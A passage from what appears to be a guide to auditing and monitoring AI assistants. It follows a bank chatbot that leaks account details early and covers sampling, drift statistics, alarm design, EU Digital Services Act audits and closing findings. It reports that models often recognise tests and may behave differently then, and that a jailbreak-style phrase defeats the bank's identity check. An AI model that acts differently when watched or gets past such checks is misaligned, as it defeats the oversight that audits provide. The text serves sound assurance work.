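All these calculations assume that the sample resembles the conversations the auditor wants to know about. Suppose the bank's software doesn't save conversations that crash during the identity check, and 200 conversations went missing this way in August. If the assistant disclosed details too early in 10 of them, the auditor would miss those failures even after reading every saved conversation. The auditor should therefore compare the logs with a record that the logging software doesn't produce, such as the account system's list of lookups.

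A company that picks the sample can bias it without meaning to, as OpenAI did when its first selection of transcripts for METR left out most of the relevant activity. The European Union's rules for auditing very large online platforms require the auditor to choose the sample "without interference by the audited provider" and to justify its size and method in the report. Under these rules, an omission from the company's data is a misstatement, whether or not it was deliberate.

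Test prompts can differ from real use. Testers tend to write complete sentences and ask for one thing at a time, while customers misspell words, change the subject and paste in old emails. A failure in an artificial test may also be weak evidence of how the system will behave with customers. Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science Blog that the importance of such a failure depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

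Models can often recognise a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had correctly guessed that it was being tested and told the evaluators so. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that all 12 models studied could distinguish tests from real use at rates well above chance, and that newer models from the leading companies did better than older ones. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well, or might behave badly because it assumes its actions have no real consequences.

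It is less clear how often models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same when they said they were being tested, but also an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *User awareness in frontier models*, a Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues of how models respond to different people, points out that many tests use invented names and companies and so may miss behaviour that depends on who is really asking.

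The auditor can reduce these problems by building tests from real conversations, with the customers' details replaced, and by comparing the test results with the logs. If the assistant mishandles 2% of expired codes with real customers but none in several hundred tests, the tests are probably misleading.

### The bank's sample

Before reading anything, the auditor writes down this plan:

1. Check the count. The bank's search of August's 20,000 website conversations found 4,000 in which someone asked for account details. The auditor compares the logs with the account system's list of lookups, and reads a random 300 of the other 16,000 conversations to look for requests that the search missed.
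2. Divide the 4,000 by risk. In 400 of them, the customer entered a code that was wrong or had expired. The auditor expects more failures there.
3. Read all 400, and a random 1,200 of the remaining 3,600. Two people read each conversation, and a third settles disagreements.
4. Decide whether to continue. Four failures would show that the claim is false. If there are none, the auditor reads another 700 of the lower-risk conversations, since 1,900 clean ones would be enough to confirm the claim with 95% confidence. If there are one to three, it reads all the rest.
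5. Separately, make 300 attempts to get details from test accounts, trying 15 tricks 20 times each.

The lookups match the logs, and the 300 other conversations contain no missed requests. By the 3/n rule, the search could still have missed up to about 1% of the 16,000, or 160 requests. The main sample gives these results:

| Conversations | Total | Read | Early disclosures found | Each one counts as | Estimated total |
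|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or expired code | 400 | 400 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| All others | 3,600 | 1,200 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Together | 4,000 | 1,600 | 10 | | 12 |

The estimated failure rate is 12 in 4,000, or 3 in 1,000. Without the weights, it would have been 10 in 1,600, about twice as high. The estimate of 3 failures in the lower-risk group is based on a single failure in the sample, and the true number could be as high as 12 at 95% confidence. That would bring the total to 21, or about 5 in 1,000.

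The bank's claim is false even if every unread conversation was clean, because the auditor has already found 10 failures and the claim allows at most 3. Adding 160 missed requests, all of them clean, would still leave a rate of about 2.4 in 1,000. The auditor can stop reading, and it also has a place to start the repair, because the customer had entered an expired code in eight of the nine failures in the higher-risk group.

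In the targeted tests, one phrase gets past the identity check in 14 of 20 attempts, although nobody used it in the sample of conversations that the auditor read. The auditor cannot estimate how often this failure happens in real use, but tells the bank the same day because any fraudster who learns the phrase could use it on other customers' accounts.

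## Monitoring the system between audits

The auditor's sample shows how the bank's assistant behaved in August. If the failure rate doubles in October, the next full audit may not detect the increase for most of a year. Someone has to monitor the assistant in the meantime, and the value of the monitoring depends on whether managers do it, auditors do it, or auditors check how managers do it.

### Monitoring, auditing and assurance

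For decades, auditors have tried to test computer systems continuously. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991, reprinted in 2018) describes software that AT&T Bell Laboratories developed for AT&T's internal auditors, who had to check large systems that left no paper records. The software extracted key figures from copies of the reports that managers already received and raised an alarm when a figure passed a set limit. In a billing system, one such figure was the number of bills held back because of serious errors.

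The software also checked whether the figures agreed with one another. *The CPAS / CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) gives an example in which the dollars billed should equal the invoices received, minus those that failed checks, adjusted for any change in the value of invoices held back. Auditors could run a test every day that they would normally run once a year.

The usual definitions come from GTAG 3, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. In 2025 the IIA replaced the second edition, *Continuous Auditing* (2015), with *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, which uses the terms in much the same way.

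| Term | Who does it | Meaning | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Management | Ongoing checks that controls are working | The product team's software flags any conversation in which a balance appears before the one-time code |
| Continuous auditing | Internal auditors | Frequent, largely automated assessments of risks and controls | Each night the auditors' own software compares the account system's lookups with the codes customers entered |
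| Continuous assurance | Internal auditors, for the board and executives | Continuous auditing combined with tests of management's monitoring | The auditors report whether the identity check works and whether the product team's software would notice if it stopped |

Auditors, unlike managers, mostly cannot act on what they see while the process is still running. Vasarhelyi argued that auditing therefore falls short of monitoring, which requires constant measurement, a standard to compare it with, and a chance for management to step in promptly.

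A check can count as continuous even if it runs only once a month. The IIA suggests looking for duplicate invoices daily, payroll errors every pay period and missing software updates monthly, depending on the risk and on how closely management is already watching. GRC Report's *The Idea of Continuous Assurance* similarly suggests that auditors watch derivatives trading almost all the time and recruitment far less often. It also warns that auditing transactions doesn't show that a control works, or even that it exists. For example, the bank could go a month without a leak because nobody tried to get past the identity check.

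### Why a second dashboard adds nothing

Suppose the product team's dashboard shows two early disclosures in September. The internal auditors build their own dashboard, which applies the same rule to the same database and also shows two. The board now has two reports that agree, but both leave out any disclosures in the crashed conversations that the bank's software doesn't save.

If the product team's check misses 20% of failures and the auditors' check independently misses 20%, both will miss only 4%. But if the auditors copy the product team's data and rules, both will miss the same 20%. The AT&T software was vulnerable to this because it relied on copies of management's reports. Comparing the figures in those reports would have caught some errors, but not a transaction missing from all of them.

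The auditors will learn more by testing the dashboard itself. The IIA's procedures include reviewing the anomalies that monitoring has detected and what management did about them, and judging whether management is determined to fix problems and keep them fixed. They also include testing the security of the monitoring system and the controls over changes to it. At the bank, the auditors could check the saved conversations against the account system's lookups, as the outside auditor did for August, and find out who last changed an alarm threshold.

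Auditors could also test the monitoring software by planting failures. Suppose they add 50 invented conversations with an early disclosure to the stream it checks, and it flags 41. The software missed 18% of them, but with only 50 cases, its true miss rate for this kind of failure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 31%. The auditors should keep a list of the invented conversations so that the bank can remove them from its statistics afterwards.

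The IIA recommends that internal auditors do less continuous auditing where management's monitoring is comprehensive, and more where it is patchy. This avoids duplicated work, but comprehensive monitoring can still be wrong. In 2015 the IIA wrote that auditors who cut back "should" test whether the monitoring is reliable. In the corresponding 2025 passage, it wrote only that this "may be beneficial", although it still lists testing management's monitoring among internal audit's responsibilities. The older wording is better, because auditors who cut back without these tests are trusting management to monitor reliably.

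### A working arrangement

The bank should start with an inventory of its AI systems, because probably nobody will monitor a system that isn't on it. Each entry would list the system's name, model version, model supplier, instructions and tools, the people it serves and the manager responsible for it. The website assistant and the phone-app assistant need separate entries because they have different instructions and identity checks.

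The bank then chooses a few indicators for each system. The thresholds and times below are examples, and another bank might reasonably choose others.

| Indicator | What the bank counts | When the alarm goes off | Owner | First response within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe failures | Account details disclosed before a valid code | Any confirmed case | Head of the product team | 1 hour |
| Ordinary failures | Wrong answers in a random 100 conversations about fees each week | A running score reaches its limit | Quality manager | 2 working days |
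| Complaints | Complaints about the assistant per 10,000 conversations | Twice the average of the past three months | Complaints manager | 2 working days |
| Overrides | Share of the assistant's card freezes that staff reverse | Above 5% or below 0.5% | Card operations manager | 1 working day |
| Drift | Changes in the mix of questions, or in answers to fixed test questions | A drift index passes 0.1, or the assistant fails an identity-check test | Data analyst | 1 working day |
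| Incidents | Fraud, attacks or outages involving the assistant | Any | Security manager | 1 hour |
| Unapproved changes | Any difference between the live system and the approved version | Any | Release manager | 4 hours |

The override rate needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. If staff reverse almost no card freezes, the assistant may be very accurate, or staff may have stopped checking its decisions.

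Unapproved changes can give the earliest warning. The IIA notes that controls over computer systems often deteriorate before errors show up in the data, so in its guide it asks auditors to record the approved settings as a baseline and look for departures from it. Complaints usually come much later, and a customer whose balance was disclosed to a stranger may never find out.

### Measuring drift

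Drift is a gradual or sudden change that makes a system's past results a poor guide to its current ones. The people using the system may change, as when a lender starts to attract younger applicants. The right answers may also change while the questions stay the same, as when a bank raises its overdraft fee. The developer may also change the model.

Lenders often measure changes in their applicants with the population stability index. They sort applicants into bands and compare each band's current share with its share in an earlier period:

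> index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 20% of a lender's applicants used to fall into the low credit-score band, 50% into the middle band and 30% into the high band. The shares are now 35%, 45% and 20%. The three bands add 0.084, 0.005 and 0.041 to the population stability index, for a total of 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher is a large change. These cut-offs are conventions and don't adjust for sample size.

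A high index shows that the credit model is now scoring a different mix of people, though the model may still be accurate. The model can also become less accurate while the index stays low, if the same kinds of people become more likely to default. The lender won't know that until some of them default. The bank can test its assistant more easily, since it can ask a fixed set of questions every day and check the answers at once. It should update the expected answers whenever its fees change.

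### Alarms, owners and records

An alarm needs a named owner with the authority to act. The head of the product team, for example, should be able to disconnect the assistant from account records at night without calling a meeting. If the owner doesn't respond in time, the alarm should go automatically to the risk staff and then to a senior executive.

Vasarhelyi found from experience that several levels of alarm were desirable. At AT&T, minor alarms concerned the auditing software itself. Low-level operational alarms went to the managers running the system, higher ones prompted a special audit, and the highest warned both the auditors and top management of a serious crisis. An AI deployer should rank alarms about the auditing software higher than he did, because if the assistant's logs stop arriving, every other indicator may look healthy simply because there is nothing to count.

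Vasarhelyi also doubted that most organisations had the data and experience to set good thresholds at the start. The bank can run each indicator for a month or two before attaching an alarm to it, unless even a single case would be serious. Later changes to a threshold should need approval from the risk staff, because the easiest way for a product team to silence an alarm is to raise the threshold.

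The bank also has to keep records that let someone else reconstruct what happened. These should include the conversations, the assistant's account lookups, the version of the system in use, each alarm and its threshold at the time, and the name and reasons of anyone who dismissed the alarm. An auditor who comes once a year needs at least a year of these records, preferably in storage that the product team cannot edit. The stored copies should have the same privacy protections as the live logs.

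### Why repeated tests give false alarms

Suppose the assistant normally gets 1% of fee questions wrong, and the bank would be worried if the rate rose to 2%. Each week the quality manager runs a statistical test on that week's answers at the 5% level. Such a test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, which is tolerable for one test. Over 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

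> 1 − 0.95^52 = 0.93, or 93%

The manager should expect two or three false alarms a year from this indicator alone. With 20 indicators, there would be about one a week.

The manager could make each test stricter by dividing the 5% by 52. The resulting level of about 0.1% per week keeps the chance of a false alarm in a year to about 5%. With 100 conversations a week, the alarm would then sound only if at least six answers were wrong in the same week. But if the error rate really had doubled to 2%, that would happen in only about one week in 65, so the bank would wait more than a year on average to find out. The stricter test is slow because it leaves out the results from earlier weeks.

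### A test that the bank can read at any time

A sequential test keeps the earlier evidence by carrying a running score from one case to the next:

1. Start the score at 1.
2. For each wrong answer, multiply the score by 2.
3. For each right answer, multiply it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99.
4. Raise the alarm if the score reaches 20.

Each multiplier is the probability of that result at the feared error rate, divided by its probability at the normal rate. A wrong answer is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, so it doubles the score. A right answer is slightly less likely at 2%, so it lowers the score a little. Five wrong answers in a row would raise the score to 32 and set off the alarm. By the 500th case, it would take 12 wrong answers in total to set it off.

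If the true rate is still 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1. The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. Likewise, the bank has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm, even if the manager checks the score after every conversation.

If the true rate is 2%, the natural logarithm of the score rises on average by

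> 0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.003914 per case

The alarm goes off when the logarithm reaches ln 20, or 2.996. Dividing 2.996 by 0.003914 gives about 765 cases. The real average is nearer 830, because the last wrong answer usually carries the score some way past 20. At 100 conversations a week, the bank would find out in about eight weeks. By the same formula, an error rate of 5% would set off the alarm after about 120 cases. If the rate rose only to 1.2%, the alarm would probably never go off, since the score tends to fall whenever the true rate is below about 1.4%.

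In this simple form, the test is better at detecting a system that was faulty from the start than one that worked well and then got worse. After 2,000 cases at the normal rate, the score would typically be about 1/500, and it would then take around 2,400 cases at 2% to reach 20. The usual remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method known as a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart.

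The reset weakens the protection against false alarms. With the limit at 20, a healthy assistant would set off a false alarm about once every 7,000 conversations, and a rise to 2% would take about 600 conversations to detect. If the bank raised the limit to 200, false alarms would come about once every 80,000 conversations, but detection would take about 1,200. At 100 conversations a week, the lower limit means a false alarm roughly every 16 months, which seems acceptable in exchange for finding a real problem in half the time.

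These figures assume random, independent cases. If one customer asks the same question 30 times and gets the same wrong answer, that is closer to one failure than to 30. The bank also has to keep its grading constant. An AI grader that wrongly flags a steady share of answers does little harm here, since those flags are part of the normal rate. But a new version of the grader could shift that rate, which could be mistaken for a change in the assistant.

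The method is too slow for rare and serious failures. Distinguishing a leak rate of 2 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000 would take about 7,700 cases on average, or nearly two months of the website's requests for account details. The bank shouldn't wait that long, so a single confirmed leak sets off an alarm.

### SOC 2 and quarterly retesting

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society.

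According to Schellman, the audit firm that Desai heads, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects evidence and writes detailed reports. The tests use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC repeats them and updates the standard every quarter. Sensiba, another audit firm, says an auditor must also review the agent's code, settings and logs in real use. Certified companies include the AI firms Harvey and Cursor, and KPMG has had one of its AI systems certified.

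A quarterly test that includes a review of real logs and settings covers much more than a test of a demonstration version. But if a fault appears at a random time, the next test will be six or seven weeks away on average, and it may miss the fault.

AIUC maintains the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. Its insurance business gives it a reason to want accurate tests, but it also gains as a certifier when more companies pass. A buyer should read the SOC 2 report and the AIUC-1 results separately, and check that both cover the agent it plans to use. The AICPA is revising the criteria for SOC 2 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

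Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to be "living assessments, not stale PDFs". They propose using software to monitor what changes fastest, such as how a model responds through its public interface and whether anyone has altered its settings. They call this "continuous monitoring", but the IIA would call it continuous auditing when auditors run it. The two highest AI Assurance Levels depend on it most.

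### Cost and alarm fatigue

Continuous auditing is expensive to set up. Vasarhelyi reported that the AT&T approach probably cost more at the start than a traditional audit, partly because the developers had to collect knowledge from many more experts than expected and then keep it up to date. He thought the resulting audit was deeper and more reliable. The IIA warns that continuous auditing takes significant investment and suggests phasing it in over two or more years, beginning with the most critical systems. For a small company with one chatbot, a weekly sample and a log of changes may be enough.

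Staff time spent reviewing flagged conversations can cost more than the monitoring software. Suppose an AI grader reads all 20,000 of the website assistant's monthly conversations, catches 80% of early disclosures and wrongly flags 1% of clean conversations. In a month with 12 real disclosures, it would flag about 10 of them along with 200 clean conversations, so only about one flag in 20 would be real. Staff would need more than 17 hours to read all the flagged conversations at five minutes each.

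After weeks of this, a tired reader may start to dismiss flags without looking properly. The IIA expects many flagged items at first and says the work will shrink as controls improve and auditors refine their tests. That seems optimistic for a system whose model and users keep changing. Its more useful advice is to choose a few tests tied to important objectives instead of automating every step of an old audit. The bank can also measure fatigue by planting a few failures among the flagged conversations and counting how many the readers miss.

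### When the auditor becomes part of management

An auditor who is always present may gradually take over management's job. At the bank, an internal auditor might write a program that detects early disclosures. The product team might find it better than its own software and begin to wait for the program's alarms. Within a year, the auditor could be choosing the thresholds and telling the team which failures to fix first. At the annual audit, the auditor would then have to judge a control they had designed and were running.

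The IIA allows auditors to develop a test and then hand it over to management, but cautions that their objectivity may suffer if they own the monitoring. When the auditor begins the work, the bank could set a date for the handover. From that date, the product team would run the program and answer for its results, and a different auditor would test it. The original auditor could still advise on thresholds, but the risk staff would set them.

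Outside auditors can get into the same position, especially if they work in the company's offices for months, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. They may learn things a visiting auditor would miss, but they may also come to share their hosts' assumptions, the "cultural capture" Edwards warned about. A company should rotate such auditors and have a firm that isn't involved in the daily work periodically review their conclusions.

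The December White House statement adds to this risk because it gives internal teams and external auditors the same job. If a signatory's external auditor helps monitor the model every day, the company will need someone else to assess whether the monitoring works.

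## Reporting the findings and checking the repairs

The auditor now knows that the bank's claim about its assistant is false, and has to explain this to people who did not see the evidence. The bank's directors will use the report to decide what to repair first, and the regulator will use it to judge whether the bank made the repairs.

### What a usable report contains

| Part of the report | What the auditor would write for the bank |
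|---|---|
| Scope | The website assistant's identity checks, 1 to 31 August; the phone app is excluded |
| Criteria | Early disclosures in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations in which someone asked for account details |
| Access | The bank supplied logs and lookup records; it refused one interview, and the developer would not show the model's raw reasoning |
| Methods | Two people read each of 1,600 conversations out of 4,000; testers made 300 targeted attempts |
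| Findings | Severe: 10 early disclosures. Severe: one phrase defeated the check in 14 of 20 attempts. Minor: nobody recorded who approved the June edit to the instructions |
| Management's response | For each finding, what the bank will do, who is responsible and by when, or why it disagrees |
| Opinion | The claim is false (reasonable assurance) |
| Limits | The search for relevant conversations could have missed up to about 160; the results may not hold for a later version |

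The auditor should grade findings by the harm they could do, however rarely they turned up. For example, the phrase that defeats the identity check is a severe finding, although it appeared in none of the real conversations the auditor read. For each finding, the auditor should give the likely cause and recommend a repair. If the bank disputes a finding, the report should include the bank's full reply beside it.

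### Opinions and certificates

Accountants have four standard kinds of opinion. Suppose the bank had claimed that its identity check was switched on throughout August:

| Opinion | Meaning | When the auditor would give it |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The claim is true in all material respects | The check was on all month |
| Qualified | The claim is true except for a stated problem | The check was on all month except for six hours after a software update |
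| Adverse | The claim is wrong in a way that undermines it as a whole | The check was off most nights |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks the evidence to give an opinion | The bank deleted the records |

A qualified opinion can contain a serious exception, so readers should always look for the words "except for". A disclaimer means the auditor has given no opinion, so the system has neither passed nor failed.

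A certificate usually lists the organisation, the standard, the scope and an expiry date, but not the failure rates or the auditor's doubts. Under the general rules for certifying management systems, a company can receive a certificate while minor faults remain, if the certifier accepts its plan for correcting them. A customer who sees a certificate on a bank's website should ask for the full report it is based on.

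### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, has produced the largest public collection of such reports. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Several of the obligations auditors check concern recommender systems, which choose what each user sees. A platform must explain the main factors behind its recommendations, offer an option that does not rely on profiling the user, and assess and reduce the risks its algorithms create for society.

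The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, described in the regulation as "high but not absolute". Forvis Mazars, an audit firm, had asked for limited assurance in the first round to give platforms and auditors time to agree on what the criteria meant, but the Commission did not grant this.

For each obligation, the auditor chooses one of three conclusions:

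- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the platform set for itself.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. The regulation has no category for a qualified opinion, but auditors have found ways to express one. For example, the key in an audit report that Google (2025) published distinguishes "negative – except for" from "not in compliance" and marks the partial failures that Google has already repaired.

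If the overall opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month to adopt a follow-up report on the auditor's recommendations. It may reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe anything it did instead. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the audit report becomes public three months after the audit. The platform must also attach its contract with the auditor, so readers can see what the two agreed to leave out.

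Chatbots are now coming under these rules. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, so its search function will need independent audits (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, and the auditor has a year from then to finish, so OpenAI's first audit report is due around the end of 2027.

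### Results of the published rounds

In the first round, in 2024, auditors reported on 19 services and reached at least one negative conclusion about every one except Wikipedia, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In 2025 they reported on 23 services, and 19 of those received a negative overall opinion. The figures for 2025 come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). (KPMG itself audits some of the platforms.)

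| Platform | Negative conclusions in 2024 | Negative conclusions in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| X | At least two, on assessing and reducing risks to society | None, but a negative overall opinion |
| Wikipedia | None | The largest share of any platform |
| Snapchat | At least one | None; positive with comments overall |
| Stripchat | Not yet audited | None; the only fully positive opinion |
| TikTok | At least one; no conclusion on 6 provisions | Negative overall opinion |
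| Facebook | At least one; no conclusion on 14 provisions | No overall opinion |
| Pornhub | Not yet audited | At least one, on protecting minors |

A reader learns very little from the overall opinion, because a platform with one late notice and a platform with 15 serious failures would get the same one. If a platform had 60 obligations and a 6% chance of failing each, its chance of passing them all would be 0.94^60, or about 2%, assuming the failures were independent.

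Auditors also use the overall opinion inconsistently. In 2025, X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any single obligation but still gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. X's result doesn't seem to fit the regulation, which bases a negative opinion on at least one negative conclusion.

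The share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, which KPMG calls a steady improvement. Some of the improvement is probably real. But KPMG's percentages for the three kinds of conclusion add up to 100, so they appear to leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. A platform can therefore lower the overall negative share without repairing anything if its auditor stops giving conclusions on its weakest areas.

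The obligation platforms most often failed to meet in 2025 was to tell people promptly what happened to content they had reported and how to challenge the decision. Auditors reached a negative conclusion on this obligation in 43% of reports, and KPMG found little evidence of lasting repairs in this area.

On 1 December 2026 some reports from the third round were still unpublished. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), most companies whose reports are out compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

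### What critics say, and how auditors answer

The missing conclusions have drawn the most criticism. In 2024, auditors reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook and 6 for TikTok because the Commission was investigating the platforms. EY, Facebook's auditor, wrote that the investigations might produce "potentially significant contrary evidence", so it did not have enough evidence of its own to decide. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO recommends this approach.

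Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, objects that nothing in Article 37 lets an auditor skip an obligation because a regulator is investigating it, and that audits matter most for these obligations. The auditors have a partial defence, since the Commission's regulation allows for cases where they cannot reach a conclusion. But somebody else may always have evidence that the auditor lacks, and an auditor can still report what its own evidence shows and mention the investigation, as FTI did for X in 2024.

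Holznagel also complains that auditors avoid interpreting the law. The Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook defines this as seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but EY simply accepted Facebook's definitions. Under its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, EY will not give "opinions of legal interpretation". EY can point out that the regulation tells auditors to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks, but it also invites them to comment on those benchmarks, so an auditor can say that a definition is too weak.

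A positive conclusion can mean very little, as audits of recommender systems show. EY checked that the main factors in the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender matched the ones YouTube publishes. But it declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms because, it said, algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. Holznagel argues convincingly that these are reasons to test the algorithms, especially since the regulation explicitly suggests tests in simulated environments and hostile testing.

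KPMG counted no negative conclusions on the two Digital Services Act articles about recommender transparency and choice in 2025. Auditors still found room for improvement, and Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) includes an entry on recommender transparency. A positive conclusion on these articles doesn't show that the recommendations are harmless.

### Redactions, drafts and urgent warnings

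The Act lets a platform remove confidential information from the published report, and anything that would expose a security weakness, undermine public security or harm users. But the platform must send the complete report to the Commission and its national regulator, and explain the cuts. Holznagel points out that this power applies only to what the platform publishes, so an auditor can't use it to justify leaving something out of the audit. A company that commissions a voluntary audit can hide more, because no regulator will receive the full text unless the contract or another law requires it.

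The bank's auditor should mark each redaction where it occurs. The bank could redact the exact phrase that defeats its identity check, but not the finding that such a phrase exists or the finding's "severe" rating.

Companies also need to see a draft so they can correct mistakes. For example, the bank might point out that one of the ten early disclosures happened on a test account. But managers can also use this review to influence the wording, as OpenAI did with METR's report. The auditor can limit this by asking for written comments within ten working days and listing in the final report every substantive change made in response. The board's committee should receive the draft at the same time as the managers, so the directors can see what the managers asked the auditor to change.

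An auditor who finds an urgent danger should report it immediately, before drafting the audit report. At the bank, the auditor would call the head of the product team, who can disconnect the assistant from account records, and tell a senior executive and the chair of the board's risk committee the same day. If the weakness may lie in the model, the developer needs to know too, because other banks may be using the same model.

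The auditor's next step is harder to decide if the bank leaves the assistant running. Going straight to the press could help fraudsters, but customers remain exposed if the auditor stays silent. The contract should therefore let the auditor inform the regulator if the bank has not contained a severe problem within a fixed time, such as 24 hours. Any legal requirement to report earlier takes precedence.

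### Findings that nobody closes

A company can promise a repair in its response to an audit and not make it. In its 2024 audit of X, FTI found that the platform had not properly assessed how its recommender system, advertising and content moderation affected risks to society. X declined to follow the recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law meant. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) concludes that FTI's findings are "frozen in time".

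X was free to change auditors, and some audit regimes require it. But no one established whether X had fixed the problems or whether FTI had been wrong about them. A new auditor should have to list every finding its predecessor left open and report what happened to each.

The EU rules partly address this. Forvis Mazars pointed out that the draft rules did not specify whether anyone would audit the platform's follow-up report. The final regulation requires each audit to check whether the platform met its Article 37 duties in the previous year, including the duty to respond to the auditor's recommendations. The auditor must also reassess the original obligation. Even when this works, it can take a year, which is far too long for a bank that is revealing its customers' balances.

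### One finding from discovery to closure

Eight of the ten early disclosures at the bank came after a customer had entered an expired code. The auditor treats these eight as one finding:

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | The auditor reports the finding, and the product team disconnects the assistant from account records | Open, severe |
| 14 September | Engineers identify the cause | Open, severe |
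| 21 September | The bank submits a first repair, which fails the auditor's tests | Open, severe |
| 28 September | The bank submits a second repair, which passes | Repaired, awaiting evidence from real use |
| 1 October | The bank reconnects the assistant | Repaired, awaiting evidence from real use |
| 6 November | The auditor finishes checking the October records | Closed |

The engineers find that the software checking the codes returns "recognised, expired" when a code is too old. The model usually refuses to continue, but sometimes it treats "recognised" as a pass. The engineers change the account-lookup tool so that it releases nothing until the checking software confirms a valid code, however the model interprets the message. The bank could add a sentence to the assistant's instructions instead, but the model might still misread the message occasionally.

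The auditor first checks that its test can detect the original fault. It replays the eight conversations 25 times each on the old version, and the assistant discloses account details in 62 of the 200 runs. The assistant discloses them in none of the runs on the repaired version.

Replaying the same eight conversations doesn't show what happens when customers word things differently, so the auditor also needs new ones, and a handful would prove little. Suppose 250 customers entered expired codes in August and the assistant failed with eight of them, or 3.2%. Even without any repair, there would be a 77% chance (0.968^8) that eight new conversations would all be clean. The auditor therefore runs 3,000 varied conversations by computer. If all of them are clean, the auditor can rule out a failure rate of 0.1% or more in such conversations.

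The auditor also has to check whether the repair caused new faults. The first repair stops every early disclosure, but the bank's phone app uses the same lookup tool and doesn't ask customers for a code if they are already logged in. In the auditor's tests, the tool refuses all 500 balance requests from the app. The engineers change it to accept either a valid code or a genuine app login. Website visitors might now be able to pass as app users, so the auditor tries to make them do so, and fails. The auditor then repeats all the earlier tests, because the second repair is a new version.

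Tests still can't show what real customers will do, so the finding stays open through October. The auditor then compares every account lookup from the website that month with the record of codes customers entered, and finds a valid code before each one. It also reads all the conversations in which someone entered a wrong or expired code, to check whether the assistant disclosed details without a new lookup. It finds no early disclosures.

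The bank also has to deal with the harm already done. Its staff read the 2,400 relevant August conversations that the auditor had not read, find two more early disclosures, and notify all the affected customers. The auditor checks this work before closing the finding.

The repair may well stop the fraudsters' phrase from working too, since the tool now requires a valid code whatever anyone types. The phrase remains a separate finding until the auditor has tested it on the new version. The opinion on August also stays the same, because a repair in September cannot make the bank's claim about August true. The auditor can add a note that the bank has since fixed the problem.

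Someone who did not work on the repair should close the finding. Internal audit can do this if the outside auditor has left. If the bank decides not to fix a problem, an executive should sign for that decision, and the record should read "risk accepted" rather than "closed", which would suggest that someone had fixed it. If an expired code works again, the bank should reopen the finding under its original number so that the directors can see that the repair did not last.

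## How the board and senior management oversee monitoring

The bank's directors will not learn that a repair failed to last unless someone tells them. *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) points out that directors depend almost entirely on management for the information they use to judge a company. The executives who report on the assistant's monitoring are therefore often responsible for that monitoring. Much of board oversight is designed to reduce this dependence on management.

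### Who does what

At the bank, the board would set the limit of 1 early disclosure per 1,000 requests for account details. It would also approve a monitoring plan that lists the systems to watch, which staff check them and how often. The board should hear from internal and outside auditors without executives present, and track every severe finding until it is closed.

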